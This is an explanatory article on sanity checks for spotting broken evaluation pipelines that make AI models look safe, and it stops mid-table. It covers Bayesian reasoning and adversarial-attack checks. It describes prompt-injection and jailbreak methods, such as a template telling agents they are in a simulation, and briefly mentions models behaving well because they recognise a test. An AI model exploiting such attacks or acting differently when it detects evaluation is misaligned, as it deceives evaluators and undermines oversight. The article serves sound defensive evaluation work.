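# Sanity checks for detecting broken measurement pipelines in AI evaluation

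## How an AI evaluation produces a score, and how a fault can look like safety

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does something harmful when prompted to, or when an attacker tries to force it to. Evaluators write or borrow prompts, send them to the model and count the harmful responses. Software usually does most of this work. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an automated evaluation as one that scores individual items without direct human judgement. An evaluator may therefore report what percentage of responses were harmful after reading few or none of them.

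An evaluation suite might have 12 test families, each with 50 prompts that probe one kind of failure. One family contains requests for help with fraud, another hides instructions inside documents that the model has to summarise, and another disguises forbidden requests in a code such as base64. The 12 families have little in common. The suite reports 0 harmful responses out of 600. The model may be very robust, or a single bug in software that handled all 600 prompts may have made the model look safe in every family.

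Evaluators usually state such a result as an attack success rate (ASR). Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour. For $N$ attacks,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(R_i; P_i),$$

where $J$ returns 1 if the response $R_i$ to the prompt $P_i$ meets the criteria for success, and 0 if it does not. $J$ is the grader. It can be a person, a rule that searches for certain phrases, or a second language model. Chouldechova and colleagues separate $J$ from an ideal criterion that would classify every response correctly, and that evaluators generally cannot consult. People want to know the rate under the ideal criterion. They get the rate under $J$, computed on whatever text reached $J$. So a score of 0 out of 600 means that the grader returned 0 six hundred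 times, and it takes further evidence to get from there to a statement about the model.

### One prompt through five stages

The program that runs all this is the harness: it sends prompts, operates any test environment, collects outputs and calls the grader. The chain of steps from test items to reported score is the evaluation pipeline. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write it as a nest of functions. For a benchmark $b$ and a model $m$, the score is

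$$S_b(m) = A_b\big(E_b\big(I_b\big(m, P_b(D_b)\big)\big)\big).$$

Reading from the inside out, $D_b$ is the dataset, $P_b$ the prompt specification, $I_b$ inference (the model generating its output), $E_b$ extraction and scoring, and $A_b$ aggregation. The formula was devised for tests of cybersecurity knowledge, where a high score is good, but it does not depend on this. Each function works only on the output of the one before it. If aggregation receives a column of zeros, it cannot distinguish those caused by refusals from those caused by crashes unless an earlier stage recorded the difference.

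In the 12-family suite, the formula becomes $S_k(m) = A(E(I(m, P(D_k))))$ for $k = 1, \dots, 12$, where only $D_k$ differs between families. If any of the outer functions is broken so that it returns the same output for every input, all twelve scores are identical. A measurement fault is a defect that changes the score without changing the model's behaviour, and a shared fault is a measurement fault in a component that several families use.

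One item in the fraud family is a role-play prompt to write a text message that tricks bank customers into revealing their passwords.

A test scenario begins as a record in the dataset, with an identifier, the attack text and perhaps a field specifying where the harness should put that text. The test can break at this stage if a field contains a value that the harness doesn't recognize. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) describes such a case in a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides a malicious instruction (the payload) in material the model will read, such as an email. The harness planted the payload only when a free-text field matched one of four fixed strings. For any other value, it ran the scenario without the payload, raised no error and counted the run as an attack. Shaw calls such a scenario "schema-valid" but not "measurement-valid", because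 the file parses but the run cannot measure what the test is meant to measure.

Next the harness inserts the attack text into a prompt template, which adds the system instructions and the control markers that the model's input format requires around a user's message. If someone renames the field holding the attack text but forgets to update the template, some templating software fills the missing variable with an empty string. The model then receives its system instructions and a blank message, and replies with a greeting and an offer to help. The grader correctly marks this reply as harmless. All 600 items go through the same template, so they all get the same or a similar reply. Template errors can also be much subtler. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that misplaced whitespace or control tokens can weaken an attack without causing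 an obvious error, partly because the stray characters often disappear when the software converts tokens back into readable text.

In the third step, inference, the harness sends the finished prompt with settings such as a maximum output length and a stop sequence, a string that ends generation as soon as the model produces it. Berriche and colleagues found a benchmark whose stop sequence was the newline character. One model that reasons before it answers produced a newline during its reasoning, so generation halted and the harness stored an empty output. In a safety suite, the same setting would cut off the fraudulent text message before its first word. The whole run normally shares one configuration, so the setting would also cut off answers in the other eleven families.

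A request can also fail outright because of an expired key, a rate limit or a malformed setting. In another benchmark that Berriche and colleagues audited, the permitted output length was below the provider's minimum, so every request to one model failed and the scoring code processed the error messages as if they were answers. Worse, a safety harness can record an error as a refusal. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both images and text, counts an error message or a missing output as a "system-level refusal" because commercial services do block harmful requests that way. But a timeout can leave much the same trace, and a harness that discards the error code will count it as a refusal too.

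At the extraction and scoring stage, the grader reads the response and writes a verdict, and a small piece of code, the parser, extracts the verdict from the grader's text. The developer must decide what the parser does when it finds no readable verdict. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a harness that caught the parser's exceptions and silently substituted a middling default score, so the number came from "an error-handling branch nobody thought of as part of the metric". The equivalent in a safety harness is a default of "safe", which is easy to introduce by mistake. For example, code that searches the grader's reply for the word "harmful" and returns "safe" if the word is absent will return "safe" for an empty reply, a truncated one or an apology. When one grader serves all twelve families, a change in the format of its replies can cause every family to be scored "safe".

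*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) instead labels a verdict "unknown" if the grader fails or the parser cannot recover a label, and scores it as a failure of the model. Under that rule, a grader that stops working makes the model appear to fail every test, which someone is likely to notice. The score is still wrong, and *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) argues from an audit of benchmark scoring code that no fallback rule is a safe default.

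It is better to put such cases in a separate category of invalid runs, which give no evidence either way because of an error, an empty output or an undelivered payload. Unintelligible output arguably belongs there too. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, observe that gibberish is neither harmful nor safe and only indicates that the model could not handle the prompt. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, found that their own software recorded items it could not measure as negatives. They state the principle as "unmeasured is not negative" and changed the field to allow three values.

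Aggregation then turns the verdicts into a percentage, which depends on how invalid runs are counted. If 40 of the 50 runs in the fraud family returned nothing and 5 of the 10 working runs produced a harmful message, dividing by the valid runs gives an ASR of 50%, while dividing by all runs gives 10%. Keeping invalid runs in the denominator therefore lowers the ASR, but hides the harm completely only when every run is invalid. If all 600 runs are invalid, dividing by all runs gives 0/600, which prints as a reassuring 0%. Dividing by the valid runs is preferable here because 0/0 is undefined and will probably crash the script instead of printing a score.

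Berriche and colleagues class the choice of denominator under extraction and scoring, though its effect shows only in the totals. In the capability tests they studied, dropping invalid runs inflates the score because it leaves only the questions the model managed to answer. In a test that counts harmful responses, keeping invalid runs makes the model look safer than it is, because they add to the denominator but not to the count. A team that keeps every run in the denominator to avoid overstating capability will therefore understate the attack success rate (ASR) if it applies the same rule there.

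The more the families in a suite share, the more of the suite one fault can affect. Twelve families with separate graders have fewer common points of failure than twelve that share a grader, though they probably still use the same connection to the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to building such tests, notes that trials are not independent if they fail because of the same limitation in their environment. Trials that pass because of a shared limitation are not independent either.

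### Why a broken safety test passes

The empty string left by the stop sequence affects the score differently depending on the test. In a capability test, where a multiple-choice question expects "B", an empty answer is wrong. Six hundred empty answers produce a score of 0%, and if the model is capable, someone checks the logs that same day. Anthropic advises that when a leading model scores 0% on a task over many trials, the most likely cause is a broken task. In a test that looks only for harm, an empty answer passes because it contains none. Six hundred empty answers then produce the result the developers hoped for, an ASR of 0%.

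Zhang and colleagues write that "No attack succeeded is what a broken safety evaluation returns by default". The output of a dead component (nothing, null, an error) looks the same as that of a well-behaved model, and people look for bugs mainly when a result disappoints them, so the fault may go unnoticed. Aggregate figures offer little protection against either problem. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that bugs and misconfigurations can affect results without being visible in them.

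Some faults overstate harm. Zhang and colleagues also had a grader that treated nearly any non-refusal as a successful attack. But people are more likely to check alarming results, so one would expect the faults that survive in a long-used pipeline to mostly make models look safer than they are.

A fault is less likely to look like safety when a test also requires the model to do something. Shaw scores whether an agent finishes the user's legitimate task, both with and without an attack, separately from whether the attack worked. An agent that returns nothing is then scored as resisting every attack and failing every task, which is unusual enough to notice. Zhang and colleagues send harmless requests in the same disguise as the harmful ones, so they can detect a model that refuses everything.

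### Four explanations of a clean suite

A score of 0 out of 600, taken alone, has at least four possible explanations. One is that the model is robust, meaning that the attacks were strong and arrived intact, and the model declined or ignored them. Another is a shared fault of the kind described above.

A third possibility is that the pipeline worked but the tests were too weak to provoke the behaviour. Beyer and colleagues explain that many automated attacks search for text that will make the model open its reply with a fixed phrase such as "Sure, here". If the model would naturally use different words to agree, the search is harder and the model looks more robust than it is. Attacks written without knowledge of the model's defences can also overstate robustness. Shaw does not treat a low ASR on them as evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knows the defence can write around it.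 Finally, the model may have behaved well because it recognised a test. This is possible even when its output doesn't mention one.

A test is weak if the model receives the attack as written but the attack is ineffective, and faulty if the prompt in the model's input differs from the prompt in the dataset. By this standard, a template that loses the attack text makes a test faulty, even though the model does respond harmlessly and the grader classifies every response correctly. The misplaced whitespace that Beyer and colleagues describe is also a fault, although some of the attack gets through. The remedy for a fault is to repair the code.

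Several of these explanations can be true at once, and a model may well be robust even if the pipeline is broken. It still makes sense to check for a shared fault first, because robustness, weak attacks and recognition of the test all assume that the model responded to the 600 attacks, and a shared fault can mean that it never did. A fault is also the easiest of the four explanations to investigate, since checking for it requires no new attacks and no theory of what the model was doing.

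The main tool is the known-answer control, a case whose correct verdict the evaluator already knows. Its purpose is to test the pipeline rather than the model. In a positive control, such as giving the grader a finished phishing message, a working pipeline must report harm. Anthropic recommends the equivalent for capability tests, a working solution that every grader must pass. In a negative control, a working pipeline must not report harm. For example, Zhang and colleagues ran undisguised, harmless requests through their attack grader, so any "success" could only be the grader's error.

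## Why agreement across unrelated tests can be evidence of a fault: the probability argument

Each clean family in the 12-family suite seems to strengthen the case that the model is robust, but it also slightly strengthens the case that the pipeline is broken, because a broken pipeline can produce a clean result for every family. The frequency with which a working pipeline would give the same result determines which case gains more, and Bayes' rule can quantify this, given some assumptions.

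### The hidden failure state

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses the general case of a series of measurements that all favour one hypothesis. It allows for a small prior probability of a hidden failure that makes the measurements no longer depend on what one wants to know.

Their first example is a Roman pot found in British soil. It came from either Britain or Italy, with equal probability. A laboratory test looks for a trace element in British clay, but it gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, so the laboratory repeats it. Now suppose that 1% of pots, half of them British, came from workshops that added large amounts of the element during production. These contaminated pots test positive 90% of the time whatever their origin. After $n$ positive results in a row,

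$$P(\text{British}) = \frac{0.495 \times 0.7^n + 0.005 \times 0.9^n}{0.495\,(0.7^n + 0.3^n) + 0.01 \times 0.9^n}.$$

The terms in $0.7^n$ and $0.3^n$ come from ordinary pots, and the terms in $0.9^n$ come from contaminated ones. One positive test raises the probability of British origin from 50% to 70%, and five raise it to a peak of 95%. The probability then falls, because $0.7^n$ shrinks faster than $0.9^n$. An ordinary British pot would test negative about 6 times in 20, so 20 positives in a row make contamination a likely explanation, and on a contaminated pot the test gives no information about origin. After those 20 positives, the probability of British origin is about 62%, lower than after a single test, and more positives move it towards 50%.

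The second example is the police identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick the perpetrator out of a group. Based on eyewitness experiments, Gunn and colleagues assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. In a badly run parade, where the suspect stands out or the staff give hints, 90% of witnesses pick the suspect regardless of guilt. If 1% of parades are biased in this way and the prior probability of guilt is 50%, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls to about 52% with thirteen. Even when only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

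The idea dates back at least to the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court with 23 judges for most capital cases, which acquitted any defendant whom the judges condemned unanimously. Gunn and colleagues also mention Gregor Mendel's plant-breeding experiments, whose results match his predictions so closely that people have disputed their authenticity since the early 20th century.

Their last example is closest to an evaluation harness, because it concerns software. The Rabin-Miller test checks whether a number is prime. Each round rejects a composite number with probability at least 3/4, so a composite number survives $k$ rounds with probability at most $4^{-k}$. Cryptographers may run 64 rounds to bring this down to $2^{-128}$. But a memory error can flip a single bit in the program and make it accept every number. If this has happened with probability $p_f$, the probability of accepting a composite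 number is up to

$$4^{-k}(1 - p_f) + p_f.$$

Gunn and colleagues estimate $p_f$ at $2.6 \times 10^{-13}$ for code stored in ordinary memory for a month. That exceeds $4^{-k}$ from the 21st round onwards, so later rounds barely reduce the overall probability of error. Similarly, however many families a safety suite contains, the probability that a harmful model gets a clean result cannot fall below the probability of a fault that makes every result look clean.

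### Bayes' rule for twelve clean families

Suppose an evaluator considers three hypotheses before running the suite. Under the first, the pipeline works and the model is moderately robust, so each family comes back clean with probability 0.7. Under the second, the pipeline works and the model is near-perfect, so each family comes back clean with probability 0.99. Under the third, a shared fault makes every family come back clean whatever the model does. The priors below are illustrative.

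| Hypothesis | Prior | One family clean | All 12 clean | Prior × all 12 clean | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately robust model | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.014 | 0.012 | 8% |
| Near-perfect model | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.886 | 0.089 | 59% |
| Shared fault | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.050 | 33% |

Each posterior is the corresponding product divided by the sum of all three products, which is about 0.150. The probability of a fault has risen from 5% to 33%, mainly because the moderately robust model, the most probable explanation at the start, would almost never produce this result. The probability of the near-perfect model has also risen about sixfold.

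Adding more test families does little to distinguish a fault from near-perfection, the two remaining explanations. Each clean family multiplies the odds of a fault against near-perfection by 1/0.99, or about 1.01, so doubling them would take 69 more families. The probability of near-perfection peaks at 62% with 18 clean families and then declines slowly. With 24 families it is 61%, against 39% for a fault, and with 100 it is 42%, against 58%. An evaluation team that responds to a suspiciously clean suite by adding test families to the same pipeline is therefore wasting most of its effort, unless one of them detects a harmful response. A single correct detection would rule out the total fault assumed here.

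A positive control works much better. Suppose that the evaluator sends one known harmful case through the pipeline, and that a working pipeline flags it with probability 0.95 and a broken one with probability 0.02. If the pipeline flags it, the probability of a fault is

$$\frac{0.332 \times 0.02}{0.332 \times 0.02 + 0.668 \times 0.95} \approx 1\%.$$

If the pipeline misses the item, which has a probability of 0.98 with a fault and 0.05 without one, the probability of a fault rises to about 91%. This single item provides more information about the pipeline than hundreds of ordinary prompts because its expected result depends on whether the pipeline is faulty.

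The 0.02 assumes that the control passes through the component that might be broken. A finished phishing message handed directly to the grader does not test the prompt template. If half of the probability of a fault lies in components that the control bypasses, a flagged control only lowers the probability of a fault from 33% to about 20%.

The conclusions also depend on the priors, some more than others. In the next table, the rows that change the fault's prior keep the other two priors in their original ratio. The rows that change the near-perfect model's prior make an equal and opposite change to the moderately robust model's prior.

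| Assumption | Fault after 12 clean families | Then control flagged | Then control missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 33% | 1% | 91% |
| Fault prior 1% | 9% | 0.2% | 65% |
| Fault prior 20% | 70% | 5% | 98% |
| Near-perfect prior 1% | 70% | 5% | 98% |
| Near-perfect prior 50% | 10% | 0.2% | 69% |
| Moderate model clean in 90% of families | 13% | 0.3% | 75% |

After 12 clean families, the probability of a fault can range from 9% to 70% under reasonable assumptions, so the calculation cannot establish how likely a fault is in a particular suite. It does support running a control that exercises the suspect components, because if the pipeline flags the control, the probability of a fault is 5% or less in every row. A miss is less decisive. Someone with good reason to trust the pipeline should still think there is about a one in three chance that it works and happened to miss that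 item, and should try other controls before inspecting the software.

### Identical zeros and identical threes

Zero is a special case because a low enough true rate makes it the expected count. If the true rate is $p$ and the prompts are independent, the probability of no harmful responses in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. This probability drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/n$, so after 0 harmful responses in $n$ prompts, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is roughly $3/n$ (the rule of three). The limit is 0.5% for 0 out of 600, but 6% for a single family with 0 out of 50. A zero in one family is therefore compatible with a model that complies with one harmful request in 17.

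Both limits assume a working pipeline, and they show how easily zeros can occur without a fault. A model with a true rate of 0.1% in every family has a 55% chance of producing no harmful responses across all 600 prompts.

Identical counts other than zero are much harder to explain. Suppose each of the 12 families produces exactly 3 harmful responses out of 50. The best-fitting true rate is 6%, and at that rate a family has a 23% chance of producing exactly 3. The chance that all 12 do is $0.231^{12}$, or about 2 in 100 million, and any other shared rate makes it smaller. No degree of robustness explains the result, so one should look for a fault such as a cache that returns the first family's verdicts for all the others.

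Counts may also be too similar without being identical. A standard statistic for this compares the spread of the counts $x_k$ with the spread that chance alone would produce:

$$X^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{12} \frac{(x_k - \bar{x})^2}{50\,\hat{p}\,(1-\hat{p})},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average count and $\hat{p} = \bar{x}/50$. If all the families have the same true rate, $X^2$ should come out near 11. People usually look for large values, which mean that the families really differ. A value near 0 means that the counts vary less than chance allows. Ten families with 3 harmful responses, one with 2 and one with 4 give an $X^2$ of 0.7, and the probability of so little spread is about 1 in 100,000.

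Real families rarely share a true rate, which makes small values of $X^2$ even more unusual. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents with malicious material hidden in "skills", reusable packages of instructions and files that extend what an agent can do. Attack success rates against OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 ranged from 11.5% to 64.0% across six risk domains.

### Correlated families, partial faults and repeated runs

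The calculation for the moderately robust model multiplied 0.7 by itself twelve times, which assumes that the families are independent, but they probably aren't. A model that has learned to ignore instructions inside documents will ignore them in many kinds of document, much as a capable model tends to do well on many capability tests. Attacks also share methods. In a large public competition, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, found that one template, which told the agent it was in a simulation, was used in successful attacks on 21 of 41 target behaviours. A model that recognises that template could resist attacks in many families for that reason alone.

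Correlation between the test families makes clean sweeps more common for ordinary models, which weakens the argument. If the 12 families carry only as much information as four independent ones, the probability of a fault after a clean sweep is 14% instead of 33%. If they all rise and fall together, it is 7%, hardly above the prior. The argument therefore depends heavily on the families being unrelated, and an evaluator should ask what they have in common besides the software.

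Robustness can also vary widely between environments. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, found no successful prompt injections in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical environment, with extended thinking on and no safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. For a model like that, finding no successful injections in either environment would be surprising.

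The calculation also assumed a total fault. Gunn and colleagues point out that if the broken measurement still carries a little information, confidence first falls as the failure becomes more likely, then rises again once the weaker test has produced enough data. They chose a simple two-state model because they had no data on how real biases vary in strength. In a safety suite, a partial fault usually doesn't produce uniform zeros. Suppose the true rate is 6% and the grader catches one harmful response in ten. The model gives about 36 harmful responses in 600 prompts, and the grader counts three or four of them. The chance that it counts none is under 3%. The report will probably show low, slightly varied counts that look plausible, so a search for suspicious uniformity will not find the fault.

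A problem may also affect just one family. In some of Jin and colleagues' runs with Codex and GPT-5.5, the model provider's safety filter stopped the agent before it finished, and the benchmark recorded the attack as not observed. This happened only in the domain covering compromised software environments, where GPT-5.5 scored 11.5% and the older GPT-5.4 scored 30.8%. Jin and colleagues treat the filter as a defence, which is fair when evaluating the whole product, but the interrupted runs give little evidence about how the model itself would have behaved.

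Repeated runs need separate treatment because their counts can be stable without any fault. Jin and colleagues ran the same 60 cases three times with Codex and GPT-5.4, and the attacks succeeded in 25, 25 and 29 of them. In the domain concerned with data boundaries, successes rose from 2 out of 10 in the first run to 6 out of 10 in the second, while successes in other domains fell, so the two equal totals did not come from a cached result.

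In 16 of the 30 categories, all three runs gave the same count. With only two cases per category, some matches would occur by chance, but only about 5 would be expected if every case had the same chance of success. The excess is probably due to cases differing in difficulty. Some attacks nearly always work on a given agent and others nearly never do, so a rerun gives similar results. Different agents can agree for the same reason. In the category where an attack induces a transaction or other external action, eight of the nine agent and model combinations failed 2 cases out of 5. The $X^2$ test above therefore suits different items in different families, and will raise false alarms if applied to reruns of the same items.

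Jin and colleagues also report that none of the five attacks that tried to corrupt a model's behaviour or fine-tuning succeeded against any of the nine combinations. A fault shared by the whole suite cannot be the cause, because many attacks succeeded elsewhere in the same harness. Jin and colleagues conclude that such attacks are hard to carry out in their setup. Faulty verification scripts are also possible, but weak attacks seem more likely, because each case has its own script, so the same mistake would have to occur in all five, and three experts had reviewed every script.

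### How often real systems score zero

The prior probability that the model is near-perfect has a large effect on the answer, and public competitions give some idea of what it should be. The competitions measure success differently, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a contest in which almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that they made about 1.8 million attempts and that every model failed repeatedly on every target behaviour. Average success rates ranged from 7.0% for giving an agent conflicting objectives to 17.1% for breaches of confidentiality. It would therefore have been very hard to believe a result showing that no attack from any of twelve strong families had succeeded against a model of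 that period.

The later competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe tested only prompt injections hidden in outside material. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If every prompt in the 600-prompt suite had a 0.5% chance of success, all 600 would fail about 5% of the time, and at 8.5% this would effectively never happen.

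Successes cluster, however, so individual clean families are more common than the average success rate suggests. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and broke it on only 13 of 37 behaviours. If each of the 60 or so successes had been equally likely to fall on any behaviour, only about 7 behaviours would have stayed clean. Instead 24 did, or 65%, which is close to the 0.7 assumed above for a moderately robust model. But if one picks 12 of the 37 behaviours at random, the chance that all 12 are clean is still only about 1 in 700.

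These rates are probably higher than a typical automated suite should find. The participants were competing for money, could see how the agent responded, and knew which action they had to trigger. Weaker attacks are much more likely to produce genuine zeros. When Dziemian and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded against the open model Qwen3 VL and replayed them on Claude Opus 4.5, 0% succeeded, although the same attacks worked 25% to 64% of the time on more vulnerable models.

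By December 2026, AI models differed widely in how well they resisted prompt injection. Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public set of safety tests, measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The rates in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* range from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Suppose a suite has 12 such scenarios, with 15 attempts at each, and the outcomes are independent. Gemini 4 Argon would resist every attack about 76% of the time. Nemotron's chance of doing so would be less than one in 100 trillion, so anyone who saw it get a perfect score should assume that something had gone wrong with the test. A single prior for all AI models is therefore of little use, and the prior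 has to fit the model being tested.

Near-perfect results should also raise less suspicion as models improve. On a Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes 43.9% on the same benchmark for another new model, GPT-5.6 Luna. But near-perfect results are no longer unusual for the best systems, and raising the prior probability that a model is near-perfect from 10% to 50% lowers the probability of a fault after 12 clean families from 33% to 10%.

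When every model failed regularly, a broken harness stood out because its results were too good. Pipelines have not become more reliable since then, but a broken one can now produce the same output as an ordinary successful evaluation. Scores alone therefore give less warning, and evaluators need a comparison that should give a different result. The Decoder reports one for Opus 5, in which attacks on its browser agent succeeded in 0% of 129 scenarios with two layers of protective software switched on, and 3.7% of the time with them off. The zero alone is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, by the rule of three. The 3.7% adds evidence that the test could detect a successful attack.

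A weaker model can serve the same purpose. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques against four models. They were looking for universal jailbreaks, which they define as attacks that succeed on more than 75% of the harmful requests in a domain. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in any of five domains, from chemical weapons to cyberattacks. A result this uniform should raise the suspicion that the attacks or the grader were broken. But random combinations of the same techniques produced 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and combinations chosen by experts produced 385 and 231. Evidently the attacks could elicit harmful answers and the grader could detect them.

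FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), nevertheless calls the result "not a certificate of safety", since it tested only some of the attacks that exist. The 75% threshold is another reason for caution, because a model could comply with half the requests in a domain and still have no universal jailbreak. The success against Grok and Gemini also does not rule out a fault in a part of the pipeline that those tests did not use, such as the connection to Claude or the settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ruling that out requires a known-answer control that uses the same connection as the model under test.

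## Experiments on image classifiers: when a failed attack meant a broken attack

Researchers defending image classifiers encountered this problem years before anyone ran safety suites on chatbots. They repeatedly published defences that withstood almost every attack, only for other researchers to find that the attacks had failed because of how they were built or run. These cases led to a set of sanity checks that can expose a broken attack without knowledge of how the defence works.

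### How an attack searches, and how the search fails

An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label, such as "cat". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered to make the classifier output a wrong label. Without a limit on the alteration, the attacker could replace the cat with a photograph of a dog, so researchers set a perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. The attacker can usually change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, on a scale from 0 to 1. For small colour photographs, a typical budget is 8/255, or about 0.03, a change that people can barely see.

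The usual score is robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. An attack that does nothing leaves accuracy unchanged, so a broken attack makes the defence look excellent.

Nobody can try every permitted change, so most attacks use the gradient, which shows, for each pixel, how the classifier's error would change if that pixel were slightly brighter. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes all the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the error, brings the picture back within the budget if the total change is too large, and repeats this many times. PGD works only if the gradient is a good guide to which changes increase the error.

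Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on misleading gradients. Some defences included a step such as rounding, where a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero or wrong. Others altered the picture at random each time, so a gradient computed on one version was unreliable for the next. A third group passed the picture through such a long chain of computations that the gradient shrank to almost zero or became extremely large.

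One of the seven defences converted each pixel's brightness into a row of ones and zeros. Its developers' own attack left the classifier 50% accurate at a perturbation budget of 0.031. Athalye and colleagues kept the defence in place but used a smooth approximation of the conversion step to compute gradients, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Accuracy fell to 0%, which showed that adversarial examples existed but the first attack could not find them.

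"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" reported attacks that defeated six of seven defences completely and one partially. The attacks did not overturn the results for another defence, adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples to label them correctly. The trained classifier kept about 47% accuracy under attack, and its developers had already run the checks that the other defences failed.

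### Results that no working attack can produce

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) turned these lessons into a checklist. Its basic sanity tests compare attacks of different strength.

The attack success rate must rise with the budget, or at least never fall. Every picture within 0.1 of the original is also within 0.2 of it, so an attacker with the larger budget can always reuse what worked with the smaller one. Let $A(\epsilon)$ be the share of images on which the attack succeeds, and $A^*(\epsilon)$ the share for which an adversarial example exists. An attack cannot find what does not exist, so $A \le A^*$, and $A^*$ never decreases as the budget grows. If the measured rate falls between a small budget $\epsilon_1$ and a larger one $\epsilon_2$, then

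$$A(\epsilon_2) < A(\epsilon_1) \le A^*(\epsilon_1) \le A^*(\epsilon_2),$$

and the attack must have missed adversarial examples at the larger budget. Nothing in this argument depends on the defence, which is why a violation convicts the attack or its code however clever the defence may be.

An attack with an unlimited distortion budget must succeed on 100% of images, since it can replace each one with a picture of something else. Accuracy must also fall to the level of random guessing at high distortion. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image the same solid grey, so the classifier can only guess.

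The last test compares attacks that have different levels of access to the model. An attacker who can see inside the model can also use any attack that needs only its outputs, so an attack with more access should do at least as well as one with less. If it does worse, it is probably following misleading gradients. By the same reasoning, an attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples that a directed search misses.

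### Two defences with impossible scores

The published results for AI-Guardian, a defence presented in 2023 at IEEE S&P, a leading security conference, failed several of these tests. Carlini (2023), in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, notes that the defence paper reported attack success below 30% at a distortion budget of 2.0. Pixel values only run from 0 to 1, so that budget lets the attacker replace any image with any other, and success should have been 100%. Success also stayed below 15% when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the picture, which Carlini calls exceptionally unlikely but not mathematically impossible. On handwritten digits, one attack succeeded 20% of the time at a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time at 1.0. By the inequality above, it missed at least half of the images that were vulnerable at the larger budget.

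AI-Guardian overwrote part of each picture with a secret pattern and scrambled the labels in a secret order. Carlini recovered the secrets by querying the system. For example, he found which pixels the pattern covered by changing one pixel at a time and checking whether the output changed. Once he knew the secrets, an attack with a budget of 0.25 reduced the accuracy of the developers' released model to 0%.

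The following year, the same conference accepted Sabre, a defence that filters noise out of its input. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, found that Sabre reportedly kept about 93% accuracy at an attack budget of 0.5, where no classifier should be able to do better than guessing. On a set of spoken commands, its accuracy was 83.6% without an attack and up to 95.7% under one.

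The cause was one line of evaluation code that wrapped Sabre's filter in BPDA, a technique for getting around bad gradients. The filter already had a useful gradient, and BPDA replaced it with a poor approximation. Once Carlini removed the wrapper and ran the attack for longer, accuracy fell to 0%.

Sabre's developers replied that their filter works harder on noisier input, which would explain the higher accuracy under attack. That may be true of the filter, but an attack is always allowed to leave the input unchanged, so a working attack can never raise a classifier's accuracy. They accepted the theory behind the result at 0.5 but answered that no particular attack is guaranteed to find the adversarial examples that must exist. In saying so, they conceded that the score measured the attack. They then revised the code three times. One revision contained a rounding function whose gradient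 pointed away from the adversarial examples almost everywhere. Against the final revision, Carlini brought accuracy down to 4% just by reversing the direction of the attack's steps.

### Automatic indicators

These diagnoses depended on an expert reading the results with suspicion. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) tried to automate them in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. They describe six failures in two categories. The first two in the table below concern the error surface the attack has to search, and the other four concern how the attack searches it.

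| Failure | What triggers the indicator | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation returns an error | Approximate the step that causes it |
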